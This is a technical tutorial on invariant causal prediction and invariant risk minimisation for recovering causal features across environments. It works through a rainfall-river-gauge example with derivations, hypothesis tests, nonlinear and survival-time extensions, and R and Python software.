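# Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation as ways of recovering causal features

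## Causes, environments and invariance

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are methods for separating the features that cause a target from those that merely correlate with it. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) introduced ICP as a statistical procedure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed IRM for machine learning. Both methods need data collected under different conditions, such as in several countries or years. They rely on an old observation from econometrics that the relation between a target and its direct causes tends to hold when conditions change, while other correlations often don't.

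### What ordinary training learns

Arjovsky and colleagues open with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier does well on similar photographs but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

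Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled data, and using the landscape lowers that loss. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. If the camels appear on sand about as often, a rule based only on background colour gets roughly 85% of the pooled pictures right. Background colour also helps when the animal is small or half hidden, so using it lowers the loss even for a classifier that can recognise a cow's shape.

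The gap between 80% and 90% suggests that the landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the target changes with the conditions. A correlation that differs between two countries will probably change again in a third. Pooling the photographs discards this evidence, as does the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case of the cow on the beach. A commercial classifier, run on a few photographs of cows, labelled one on an Alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for one on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Beery and colleagues then trained a network on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from the same cameras and 41% on pictures of the same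 species from cameras at other sites in the region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, so the backdrop probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. On generated pictures containing the cue, the models scored 30 to 50 percentage points lower than on ordinary questions. However, Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and kept only the cues that lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The results therefore show that the weakness exists in models of 2025 and earlier, but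 give little indication of how often it causes errors.

### Structural causal models and interventions

Pixels don't cause one another, and "cause" is a loose word for what a cow's shape does to its label. The definition is cleaner with a few named variables. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In the simplest version the noise terms are independent of one another and no chain of causes loops back on itself. The following model, adapted from one in Arjovsky and colleagues, is the running example for the next few sections:

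- X1 = noise with variance a
- Y = X1 + noise with variance b
- X2 = Y + noise with variance c

All the noise is normal with mean zero. For example, X1 could be rainfall in the hills, Y the level of a river and X2 the reading of a gauge in the river, each measured as a deviation from its average. The equations run from cause to effect. Rain raises the river and the river moves the gauge, but pushing the gauge's needle up by hand doesn't raise the river.

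Y is the target. Its parents, or causal features, are the variables that appear in its own equation, here only X1. Its descendants are the variables that it influences, directly or through others, here X2. A descendant can be an excellent predictor; for example, a good gauge is a better guide to the river than rainfall is.

An intervention changes the equation or the noise of one or more variables. It can be drastic (fixing the gauge at zero regardless of the river) or mild (keeping the equation but making the gauge noisier). Peters and colleagues cover both kinds, and their method doesn't require knowing which variables an intervention targets. Each intervention produces a new environment, meaning a block of data from one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of features and target. In practice, environments are often existing groups. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann,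 2020) gives the examples of ten countries and of economic data split into consecutive periods. The environments that matter for prediction (the other countries, the future) usually far outnumber the ones in the data.

The risk of a predictor f in an environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error, which the running example uses throughout:

R^e(f) = E[(Y^e − f(X^e))²]

ERM minimises an average of these risks over the training environments. If a classifier must also recognise cows on beaches, its largest risk over all the environments that could occur matters more than this average.

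### Why the parents give a stable prediction

If an environment leaves Y's own equation and noise unchanged, then once the parents are fixed, the only thing still random in Y is its noise term. That noise is independent of the parents and has the same distribution in every such environment, so Y given its parents does too. Bühlmann calls this proof trivial, and it also works for nonlinear equations. In the running example, Y given X1 = 3 is normal with mean 3 and variance b, whatever happens to the rainfall or the gauge. A set of variables is called invariant if Y given that set has the same distribution in all of these environments.

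The argument works only if all of the parents are included. If one is missing, its variation becomes part of the apparent noise, which then changes under an intervention on that parent. Without X1, the river level has variance a + b, which is larger where rainfall varies more. Peters and colleagues point out that indirect causes are not a safe substitute. For example, cloud cover might predict the river level well in one country and badly in another where the same clouds bring less rain.

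Adding a descendant causes a different problem. How much a gauge reading says about the river depends on how accurate the gauge is. Given both X1 and X2, the mean of Y in the running example is

c/(b + c) · X1 + b/(b + c) · X2

which is a weighted average that leans on the gauge when c is small and on the rainfall when c is large. Change c, and the relation between Y and the pair (X1, X2) changes with it, although nothing has happened to the river.

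This second failure doesn't always occur, which matters a good deal for both methods. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) worked out which descendants of Y one can safely add to its parents. The unsafe ones are the children of Y that some intervention acts on directly, and everything downstream of those children. If nobody touches the gauge in any environment, X1 and X2 together form an invariant set, as does X1 by itself. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) uses this rule as its baseline before turning to harder cases.

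Causes imply invariance, which the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised in 1943, according to Bühlmann. ICP and IRM work in the opposite direction, looking for invariance in the data and inferring causes from it.

ICP tests whether the target's relation to each set of measured variables is the same in all environments. It returns the variables that belong to every set that passes.

IRM learns a representation, a function Φ of the raw inputs, such that the same final predictor on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. IRM is meant to handle inputs like pixels, where no single measured variable is a plausible cause.

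The backward inference, from invariance to causation, is much less secure than the forward one, because sets other than the parents can also be invariant, as with the untouched gauge. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, and every set of variables counts as invariant if the variables are jointly normal, as they are here.

### The running example in numbers

Four environments are enough to show how the two methods behave. Environment A is the reference, and each of the others differs from it in one variance. The last row of the table is a test environment, which is not in any training set. "Best weights" are the least-squares weights on X1 and X2 within that environment. The last two columns give the risk of two fixed predictors, (X1 + X2)/2 and X1 alone.

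| Environment | a | b | c | Change from A | Best weights (X1, X2) | Risk of (X1 + X2)/2 | Risk of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | rainfall varies more | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | gauge noisier | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | river itself noisier | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Test | 1 | 1 | 100 | gauge nearly useless | 0.99, 0.01 | 25.25 | 1 |

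The numbers come from one formula. Substituting the model's equations into the squared error of a predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 gives the risk

(1 − w1 − w2)²·a + (1 − w2)²·b + w2²·c

An ordinary regression on the pooled data from A and B is ERM with squared error. In both environments b = c = 1. The first term is zero when w1 = 1 − w2, and the rest, (1 − w2)² + w2², is smallest at w2 = 1/2. The best weights are the same in both environments, so the pooled regression predicts (X1 + X2)/2 however many data points each contributes. Its risk is 0.5, half that of X1 alone, so using the gauge is the right choice if all future data will be like A and B.

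When the gauge silts up and c becomes 100, the pooled predictor's risk rises to 101/4, or 25.25. Predicting from rainfall alone still has a risk of 1. The pooled predictor is now far worse than always guessing the average river level, which has a risk of a + b = 2.

Even with a smaller nonzero weight on X2, the risk grows without limit as c does, because it includes the term w2²·c. If the gauge can become arbitrarily noisy and rainfall arbitrarily variable, the only weights with a bounded worst-case risk are those in Y's own equation, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, but they double the risk in A and B. Bühlmann states the general result for linear models, which is that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over perturbations of any strength, as long as the perturbations do not change Y's mechanism.

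The failure depends on what the training data contain. Pfister and colleagues show for linear models that pooled least squares gives less weight to the unstable features as the interventions in the training data get stronger, and none in the limit. Here too, equal amounts of data from A and C reduce the weight on X2 from 0.5 to about 0.29, and equal amounts from A and the test environment reduce it to about 0.02. Pooling fails badly when conditions after training are more extreme than any in the training set, which is the case people worry about.

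Environment D changes the noise in Y's own equation. The mean of Y given X1 is still X1, but the variance around that mean rises from 1 to 4. The causal predictor, X1 alone, therefore does worse than the pooled predictor, with a risk of 4 against 1.25. ICP in its basic form excludes this kind of environment because Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of Y given its parents to stay fixed, while IRM allows it because Arjovsky and colleagues require only the mean to stay fixed.

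## Running invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction takes a table with one column for the target, one for each candidate variable and one that labels the environment. It returns a list of variables, with confidence intervals for their coefficients in the target's equation. Peters and colleagues developed it mainly for linear models, where it needs little more than ordinary regression and a test that compares regressions between environments.

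### The procedure

For a set S of candidate variables, the null hypothesis H0(S) is that one regression equation holds in every environment e:

Y^e = X^e γ + ε^e

The coefficients γ are the same in every environment and are zero for variables outside S. The noise ε^e is independent of the variables in S and has the same distribution in every environment. The formula omits a constant term. If S is empty, H0(S) means that Y has the same distribution in every environment.

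The analyst picks a significance level α, usually 5%, and then does the following:

1. Test H0(S) at level α for every subset S of the candidates, from the empty set to the full set. The accepted sets are those that the test does not reject.
2. Return the variables that belong to all of the accepted sets. If the test rejects every set, return nothing.
3. For each accepted set, regress Y on that set in the pooled data and compute 1 − α confidence intervals for the coefficients. The coefficient of any variable outside the set counts as exactly zero.
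4. For each variable, report the union of its intervals over the accepted sets.

Step 3 can pool the environments because the true parents form an invariant set, so a single regression on them is valid in every environment. The larger sample makes the intervals narrower.

Peters and colleagues show that one can also create environments by splitting observational data on any variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time. One could split the river data by season, but not by gauge reading, because the gauge responds to the river. Merging environments is also safe and gives each test more data, but it can hide the differences that the method relies on.

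### Environments A and B by hand

With unlimited data, the tests reduce to comparing a few numbers. In the running example, environments A and B differ only in the rainfall variance a, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. The other two noise variances are 1 in both.

The variance of the river level Y is then a + 1, which is 2 in A and 5 in B. The gauge reading X2 has variance a + 2 and covariance a + 1 with Y. Regressing Y on X2 alone therefore gives a coefficient of (a + 1)/(a + 2), and the residual variance equals the same fraction. The other two rows of the table follow from the formulas in the previous section.

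| Set S | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | rejected |
| {X2} | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | rejected |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accepted |
| {X1, X2} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | accepted |

All the variables are jointly normal with mean zero, so equal coefficients and equal residual variances are enough for H0(S) to hold. The two accepted sets have only X1 in common, so ICP returns {X1}, which is correct.

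With 1,000 observations from each environment and α = 5%, the set {X1} gives a confidence interval of about 0.97 to 1.03 for the coefficient of X1, while {X1, X2} gives about 0.47 to 0.53. Their union excludes zero and includes the true value of 1, but it doesn't show whether the coefficient is near 1 or near 0.5. For X2, the union consists of zero and an interval around 0.5, so X2 may have no effect.

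### Why ICP intersects the accepted sets

Neither predictive accuracy nor the p-value is a reliable way to choose among the accepted sets. {X1, X2} has half the residual variance of {X1}, so choosing the set that predicts best would wrongly identify the gauge as a cause of the river. The null hypothesis is true for both sets, so each is about equally likely to have the higher p-value.

In fact, no rule could choose correctly between the two using only A and B. Consider a different model, in which the gauge really does move the river:

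- X1 = noise with variance a
- X2 = X1 + noise with variance 2
- Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + noise with variance 1/2

For every value of a, these equations give the same joint distribution as the running example with both other variances set to 1. Someone who has only the data from A and B can't tell which model produced them. The parents of Y are {X1} in one model and {X1, X2} in the other, so the only safe claim is that X1 is a parent, which is exactly what intersecting the accepted sets gives.

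Adding environments can make the estimates more precise. In environment C the gauge is noisier, so the coefficients for {X1, X2} are (0.8, 0.2) instead of (1/2, 1/2). Given enough data from A, B and C together, the test rejects {X1, X2}, leaving only {X1}. The output is still {X1}, but the interval for its coefficient narrows to a small range around 1, and X2's coefficient is zero.

### The coverage guarantee

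Write S* for the set of true parents, and suppose that the test wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α. The proof that ICP rarely returns a false cause has three lines:

1. H0(S*) is true, so the test rejects S* with probability at most α.
2. If the test doesn't reject S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the output can contain only members of S*.
3. The output therefore lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α.

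ICP needs no correction for multiple testing, even if it runs a thousand tests, because only wrongly rejecting S* can put a false cause in the output. Nobody knows in advance which set is S*, but as long as it is among the accepted sets, mistakes about other sets can't add a false cause. Failing to reject a set that isn't invariant can only remove variables from the intersection.

The coefficient intervals can miss the true coefficients if the test rejects S*, or if it accepts S* but the interval computed from S* misses them. Each of these errors has probability at most α, so the intervals contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. Setting α to 2.5% makes this probability at least 95%.

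The guarantee is one-sided, since an empty output satisfies it. Finding all the parents requires further conditions on the environments. The guarantee also assumes H0(S*), which is false if, for example, some environment changes Y's own equation.

Peters and colleagues checked ICP's error rate on simulated linear models with normal noise, using 100 settings with 1,000 data sets each. At α = 5%, ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, and often well below. Each alternative, including ordinary regression and several algorithms that reconstruct a whole causal graph, reached 40% or more in some setting. ICP was less impressive at recovering the exact set of parents. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, whereas LiNGAM, one of the graph algorithms, did best in 54. Since the simulated data met ICP's assumptions, the low error rate mostly confirms that the proof and the code are right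 and is little evidence of how ICP performs on real data.

### Two tests for a single set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests of H0(S). Both check only whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment, rather than the whole distribution of the residuals. The proof above still holds, because any set that satisfies H0(S) also meets this weaker requirement. However, neither test can detect a difference between environments in, say, the skewness of the residuals.

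**Method I** is based on a test that Chow published in 1960. For each environment e, it fits the regression of Y on S to the data from all the other environments and uses the result to predict Y in e. Let D be the vector of the n_e prediction errors. If the noise is normal and the null hypothesis holds, the statistic

Dᵗ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂² · n_e)

has an F distribution with n_e and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where n₋ₑ is the number of observations outside e. Here σ̂² is the residual variance in the other environments, and the matrix Σ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The statistic is roughly the average squared error in e divided by the error one would expect, so a value well above 1 is evidence against S. Method I rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments. This division is a Bonferroni correction, which stops the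 chance of a false rejection from growing with the number of comparisons.

In the running example, suppose we fit each regression on A and use it to predict B. For the empty set, the average squared error in B is 5 and the expected value is 2, a ratio of 2.5. For {X2}, the coefficient from A is 2/3, which gives an average squared error of 1 in B when the expected value is 2/3, a ratio of 1.5. For {X1} and {X1, X2}, the ratio is 1.

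With 100 observations from each environment and α = 5%, the cut-off is about 1.49. Method I rejects the empty set nearly every time, but rejects {X2} only about half the time. When it fails to reject {X2}, the accepted sets {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2} have no variable in common, so ICP returns no variables. With 1,000 observations from each environment, the cut-off falls to about 1.13 and Method I almost always rejects both the empty set and {X2}.

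**Method II** fits one regression of Y on S to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean residual with the mean in the rest of the data, and an F-test compares the variances. The method applies a Bonferroni correction across the environments to each kind of test, and rejects S if twice the smaller of the two resulting p-values is below α.

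Every mean is zero in A and B, so only the comparison of variances can reject a set. For {X2}, the pooled coefficient is 7/9 if the environments are equally large, and the residual variances are 57/81 in A and 69/81 in B. Their ratio is only 1.21 because the pooled coefficient fits both environments fairly well. By a rough calculation, Method II needs about 700 observations per environment to have a 50% chance of rejecting {X2}, compared with about 100 for Method I.

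This example may exaggerate the difference, since Peters and colleagues found very similar results with both methods in their simulations. Method II is also faster, because Method I has to invert a matrix with a row for every observation in the environment. For large samples, Peters and colleagues suggest running Method I on a random few hundred observations. Unlike Method I, Method II extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression, but it is only approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. For a linear model with normal noise and a moderate amount of data, Method I seems the better choice.

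### Nonlinear models

If Y depends on its parents in a nonlinear way, a linear regression on the true parents can differ between environments. Linear ICP then tends to reject the true set, and the guarantee no longer holds. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which the output includes an effect of Y:

- X1 = a shift that depends on the environment + noise
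- Y = X1 + X1²/2 + noise
- X2 = X1²/2 − X1 + Y + noise

The noise terms are normal with equal variances. Substituting the equation for Y into the last line gives X2 = X1² plus two noise terms, so including X2 can capture the curvature that a linear regression on X1 alone misses. A linear regression of Y on both variables leaves residuals with the same distribution in every environment, and no other set of predictors does. With enough data, linear ICP therefore returns {X1, X2}, although X2 is a child of Y.

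This example needs carefully matched equations. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe another kind of failure, which they consider less serious. In their example, Y = X2² − X3² + noise, where X2² = 3·X1 + noise and X3² = 2·X1 + noise. A linear regression on the true parents, X2 and X3, isn't invariant, but a regression on X1 is, because substituting for X2² and X3² gives Y = X1 + noise. Linear ICP therefore finds an indirect cause instead of the direct ones.

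Their remedy is to replace the null hypothesis with a more general one:

H0(S): Y is independent of the environment label E, given the variables in S.

S is an invariant set whatever the shape of the relation, and E can be continuous. The intersection and the proof stay the same.

The hard part is the test. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that if S contains a continuous variable, no test of this hypothesis can both control false rejections and have useful power without further assumptions. Every practical test has to assume that the relation between Y and S is simple in some way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six, of which these three are the easiest to describe:

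- *Invariant residual distribution* is a nonlinear form of Method II. It fits a flexible regression of Y on S to the pooled data and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment.
- *Invariant target prediction* checks whether the environment label improves the prediction of Y from S.
- *Invariant environment prediction* checks whether Y improves the prediction of the environment from S.

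Each test can miss some violations of invariance. Invariant target prediction can't reject the empty set in environments A and B, because the average river level is zero in both, so knowing the environment label doesn't help to predict it. The residual test can miss a change in the relation between X and Y. Suppose that Y has a slope of 2 on X in one environment and −1 in the other, with the same noise and equal amounts of data. The pooled slope is 1/2, which leaves residuals of 1.5·X plus noise and −1.5·X plus noise. If X is symmetric around zero, these have the same distribution. Also testing whether the residuals are correlated with X within each environment can catch this case.

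In simulations with nonlinear models, Heinze-Deml and colleagues found that all six tests kept the average rate of false selections below the nominal 5%. The residual test, which fitted smooth additive regressions and compared the location and spread of the residuals, was the most reliable at finding parents, but none of the tests found many. Heinze-Deml and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the output and the true parents (the number of variables in both divided by the number in either), which is 1 for a perfect answer. The average overlap was at most about a third for a target with one parent and at most about a tenth for a target with three.

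For one of the targets, going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made the results worse. The flexible regressions are slightly biased, and in a large enough sample the bias becomes significant, so the test rejects the true parents too often. This is a reason to try linear ICP first. Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest doing so, and expect it to have more power if the relations are linear. If it rejects every set, they suggest moving to the nonlinear version, at half the significance level to allow for the two attempts.

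Their real example concerns fertility rates. The data come from the United Nations, with continents as the environments and nine candidate causes. At α = 10%, nonlinear ICP accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable is in all three, so the output is empty. However, every accepted set contains either infant mortality or under-five mortality, which are so highly correlated that one can replace the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a pair a defining set, meaning a set that shares at least one variable with every accepted set and would no longer do so if any of its variables were removed. By the same reasoning as in the coverage proof, a given defining set contains at least one true parent with probability at least 1 − α. There were seven defining sets for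 this data, and the pair of mortality rates was the smallest.

This conclusion holds only if the continent affects fertility solely through the nine variables, which is hard to believe. Religion and access to contraception, for example, also vary between continents. The authors describe their choice of variables and environments as debatable.

### Categories, counts and survival times

Many targets are not measurements with noise added. A patient lives or dies, and a survival time may be known only to exceed five years. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extend ICP to such cases. They use transformation models, a family that includes linear, logistic and ordinal regression and the Cox model for survival times. In the simplest members of the family, the probability that Y is at most y, given x, has the form

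P(Y ≤ y | x) = F(h(y) − xᵗβ)

where F is a fixed distribution function and h is an increasing function fitted to the data. Taking F to be the logistic curve, with a yes-or-no target, gives logistic regression.

ICP also needs a residual suited to these models. Kook and colleagues use the score residual, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to h. In linear regression this is the ordinary residual, up to scale. In logistic regression it is, up to sign, the outcome minus its predicted probability, so a patient who died and whose predicted probability of death was 0.7 has a residual of 0.3.

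Their main test, TRAM-GCM, works as follows for a yes-or-no target and two environments:

1. Fit a logistic regression of Y on S and compute the residuals.
2. Predict the environment from S with a random forest, and subtract the predicted probability from the environment label (0 or 1).
3. Test whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. If they are, reject S.

Kook and colleagues illustrate this with 500 simulated observations in which X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and the environment shifts both X1 and X2. Of the three non-empty sets of predictors, only {X1} gave uncorrelated residuals, although {X1, X2} predicted Y more accurately.

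Step 2 protects the test from small errors in the model for Y. The false rejection rate approaches α in large samples as long as the product of the mean squared errors of the two fits shrinks faster than 1/n, so one fit can be mediocre if the other is good. A simpler alternative, TRAM-Wald, adds the environment to the regression and tests whether the environment's coefficients are zero. It had high power in simulations, but its false rejection rate rose above α even when the model was only slightly misspecified, for example because it omitted a nonlinear effect.

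TRAM-GCM and TRAM-Wald both detect shifts in the average of Y given S. The average river level is the same in environments A and B, and only its variance differs, so neither test has any power to reject the empty set there. ICP with either test would therefore almost always return the empty set, however much data one collected. If the environments differ mainly in variance, one of the tests that compare residual variances is a better choice.

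Kook and colleagues applied the method to 9,105 critically ill hospital patients, with survival time as the target. The environments were groups of patients with different numbers of other illnesses. In an ordinary Cox regression, every predictor except race was significant, whereas ICP returned only cancer and age.

This study also reports a p-value for each variable, which shows how close the other variables came to being selected. A variable's p-value is the largest p-value of any set that leaves it out. If the test rejects all sets, every variable gets a value of 1. With TRAM-GCM, cancer had a p-value below 0.001 and age had 0.003, while the other six predictors had values between 0.157 and 0.239. Dementia's value of 0.176 means that the test accepted at least one set without it. Dementia could still be a cause, as could any other variable with a high value.

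The result depends on the assumption that the number of other illnesses has no direct effect on survival, which seems doubtful because those illnesses could themselves be fatal. Kook and colleagues argue that a direct effect would have left the output empty, but that is true only if the tests are powerful enough to reject every set. They had also tried the method on roughly ten real data sets and often got an empty output, so the hospital example is probably one of the more favourable cases.

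### Software

The original implementation is Meinshausen's (2019) R package *InvariantCausalPrediction*, which covers linear models and has an experimental version for data with hidden variables. There are two simple implementations in Python. *causalicp* includes only Method II, according to its documentation, and *ICPy* implements a basic version of the procedure, according to its PyPI page.

For nonlinear models, Heinze-Deml's R package *nonlinearICP* returns the accepted sets, their intersection and the defining sets. It may no longer be on CRAN, the central archive of R packages. R Observatory's page for the package gives a removal date of 30 April 2026, because e-mail to the maintainer was undeliverable. The six tests are in a separate package, *CondIndTests*, by Heinze-Deml, Peters and Munk (2019). For data ordered in time, CRAN has *seqICP* (2017), which controls the error rate exactly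 in its linear version but only approximately in its nonlinear one.

The most recently updated of the R packages is the one that Kook (2025), in *Package {tramicp}*, documents. It has a separate function for each type of regression, such as `glmICP` for logistic regression and `coxphICP` for survival times. For the running example, the call would be:

`lmICP(Y ~ X1 + X2, data = d, env = ~ E, test = "var.test")`

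The last argument replaces the default TRAM-GCM test, which can't reject the empty set in A and B, with `"var.test"`, which compares the variances of the residuals.

Two further options shorten the search. `max_size` limits the size of the sets tested, and `mandatory` names variables that every set must include, such as causes already known from other research. In the hospital data, Kook and colleagues made age, dementia and diabetes mandatory, which cut the number of sets from 256 to 32, and the method still identified cancer as a cause. The function `invariant_sets` lists all the accepted sets. It is worth running every time, because the intersection can be empty if the test accepted every set, if it rejected every set, or if two correlated variables can replace each other.

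## Running invariant risk minimisation

Like ICP, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses a target and an environment label for each example, but its inputs can be raw images, and its output is a trained predictor instead of a list of variables. In practice, IRM is ordinary training with one extra penalty term. The hard parts are understanding what the penalty measures and choosing its weight, λ.

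### What IRM was meant to fix

Arjovsky and colleagues had three complaints about ICP, the most important being that it needs candidate variables that could plausibly be causes, which pixels are not. In *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, Bottou quotes a report by Muktewar and Wallace that makes the same point. It is hard even to start drawing a causal graph over pixels, so IRM drops the graph and keeps only the invariance.

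They also object that ICP takes too much computation, because it tests every subset of the candidate variables. Even a two-channel image of 14 by 14 pixels has 392 inputs, and so about 10^118 subsets. Their third objection, that ICP is linear, applies only to the original version, because Heinze-Deml and colleagues had already extended it to nonlinear models.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) write in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that ICP and its relatives select subsets of features, mostly with independence tests, whereas IRM searches a continuous space of feature transformations. Gradient descent can do this search even with millions of parameters. However, IRM has no hypothesis test, so it lacks the guarantee that limits how often ICP returns a false cause.

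### The objective

In an image classifier, the final predictor w could be the last layer and the representation Φ everything before it. Writing w∘Φ for the two applied in sequence, the objective is:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The constraint holds if the same final predictor w, applied to the representation Φ, is a best predictor in every environment. If Φ outputs the background colour in the cow pictures, the best predictor differs between the two countries, because green indicates a cow more reliably in one than in the other. If Φ outputs the animal's shape, the same predictor should be best in both.

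With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), the best unrestricted final predictor is the mean of Y given Φ. The constraint then requires this mean to be the same in every environment, for each value of Φ that occurs in all of them. A representation that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint. In the running example, if Φ contains no information, always predicting zero is optimal in every environment. Minimising the total risk rules out such a representation when a better one exists.

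Arjovsky and colleagues also considered two simpler approaches. One minimises the largest training risk instead of the average. They prove that under mild conditions the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so this amounts to ERM with different weights. In environments A and B it again gives the pooled predictor (X1 + X2)/2.

The other approach, common in domain adaptation, is to learn a representation that has the same distribution in every environment. This fails when the distribution of the causes changes between environments. Rainfall varies more in B than in A, and the only linear combinations of X1 and X2 with the same distribution in both are multiples of X2 − X1, in which the rainfall cancels out. Matching distributions would therefore remove rainfall, the only cause of the river level.

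### From the constraint to a penalty

The objective is a two-level problem, since every change to Φ requires solving a new optimisation in each environment to check the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment. They derive this penalty for a linear final predictor and squared error, then extend it to other losses.

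The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best weights. By the standard least-squares formula, these are

w^e = E[ΦΦᵗ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

The trouble comes from the inverse. Take the representation Φ = (X1, k·X2) in the running example, with w = (1, 0). The number k controls how strongly the gauge enters the representation, so a useful penalty would fall smoothly to zero as k does. In environment A, the best weights on X1 and X2 are (1/2, 1/2), so the best weights on X1 and k·X2 are (1/2, 1/(2k)). The regression compensates for a smaller feature with a larger weight. The squared distance from (1, 0) is then

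1/4 + 1/(4k²)

The penalty is 0.5 at k = 1 and about 2,500 at k = 0.01. At exactly k = 0, the gauge is removed, (1, 0) is optimal, and the penalty drops to zero. Gradient descent would never find that point. It would increase k instead, because the penalty falls towards 1/4 as k grows.

The penalty can avoid the inverse because w is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵗ]w = E[ΦY]. The new penalty is the squared norm of the difference between the two sides. In the example, the difference is (0, −k), so the penalty is k², which is smooth and has its minimum at k = 0.

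If w is free to vary, training could drive the penalty towards zero without making anything more invariant. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by it leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Fixing w prevents this, and in principle it loses no generality because Φ can absorb any invertible linear change to its outputs. One valid choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores all the outputs of Φ except the first, so Φ may as well have a single output, with w equal to the number 1.0.

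It seems odd that a constant could detect a lack of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it can for linear predictors with a convex loss. If v is the vector of weights on the raw features, one can split v into a representation and a final predictor that is optimal in every environment if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes with w, a number that multiplies every prediction, measured at w = 1. The condition therefore means that scaling all the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. If it holds, the prediction itself can serve as a one-output representation, and convexity makes 1.0 the best multiplier in every environment. Conversely, if the final predictor is already optimal, no change to it, including rescaling, can lower the risk.

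The result is IRMv1, the practical form of IRM:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Φ is now the whole predictor. With squared error, the derivative is 2·E[Φ(Φ − Y)]. For a binary target with cross-entropy, it is the average of h·(p − y), where h is the network's logit, p is the probability computed from it and y is the label. If the network has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them. For nonlinear predictors, a zero penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, which causes some of the failures described in a later section.

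### IRM on environments A and B

The running example is small enough to solve exactly. For a linear predictor v1·X1 + v2·X2, let s = v1 + v2. Putting the risk formula from the first section into the condition above and dividing by 2 gives

s(s − 1)·a + v2(v2 − 1)·b + v2²·c = 0

In A and B, b = c = 1, so the condition becomes s(s − 1)·a + v2(2·v2 − 1) = 0. It has to hold for both a = 1 and a = 4, so both terms must be zero. Therefore s is 0 or 1 and v2 is 0 or 1/2, which gives four solutions.

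| Weights (v1, v2) | Prediction | Risk in A | Risk in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | always zero | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | X1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1/2, 1/2) | (X2 − X1)/2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The last solution uses X2 − X1, which is the river's noise plus the gauge's noise, and neither changes between A and B.

IRM selects the solution with the lowest total risk, (1/2, 1/2), which uses the gauge and is the same predictor that ERM finds. Since it minimises the risk in A and in B separately, its penalty is zero, and IRMv1 returns it for every value of λ. When c is 100, its risk is 25.25, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

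IRM fails here because nothing in A and B disturbed X2, so a predictor that uses the gauge is invariant across them. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest risk, not the smallest invariant set, and using a good gauge alongside rainfall lowers the risk. ICP returned {X1} from the same data because it keeps only the variables that all the invariant sets share.

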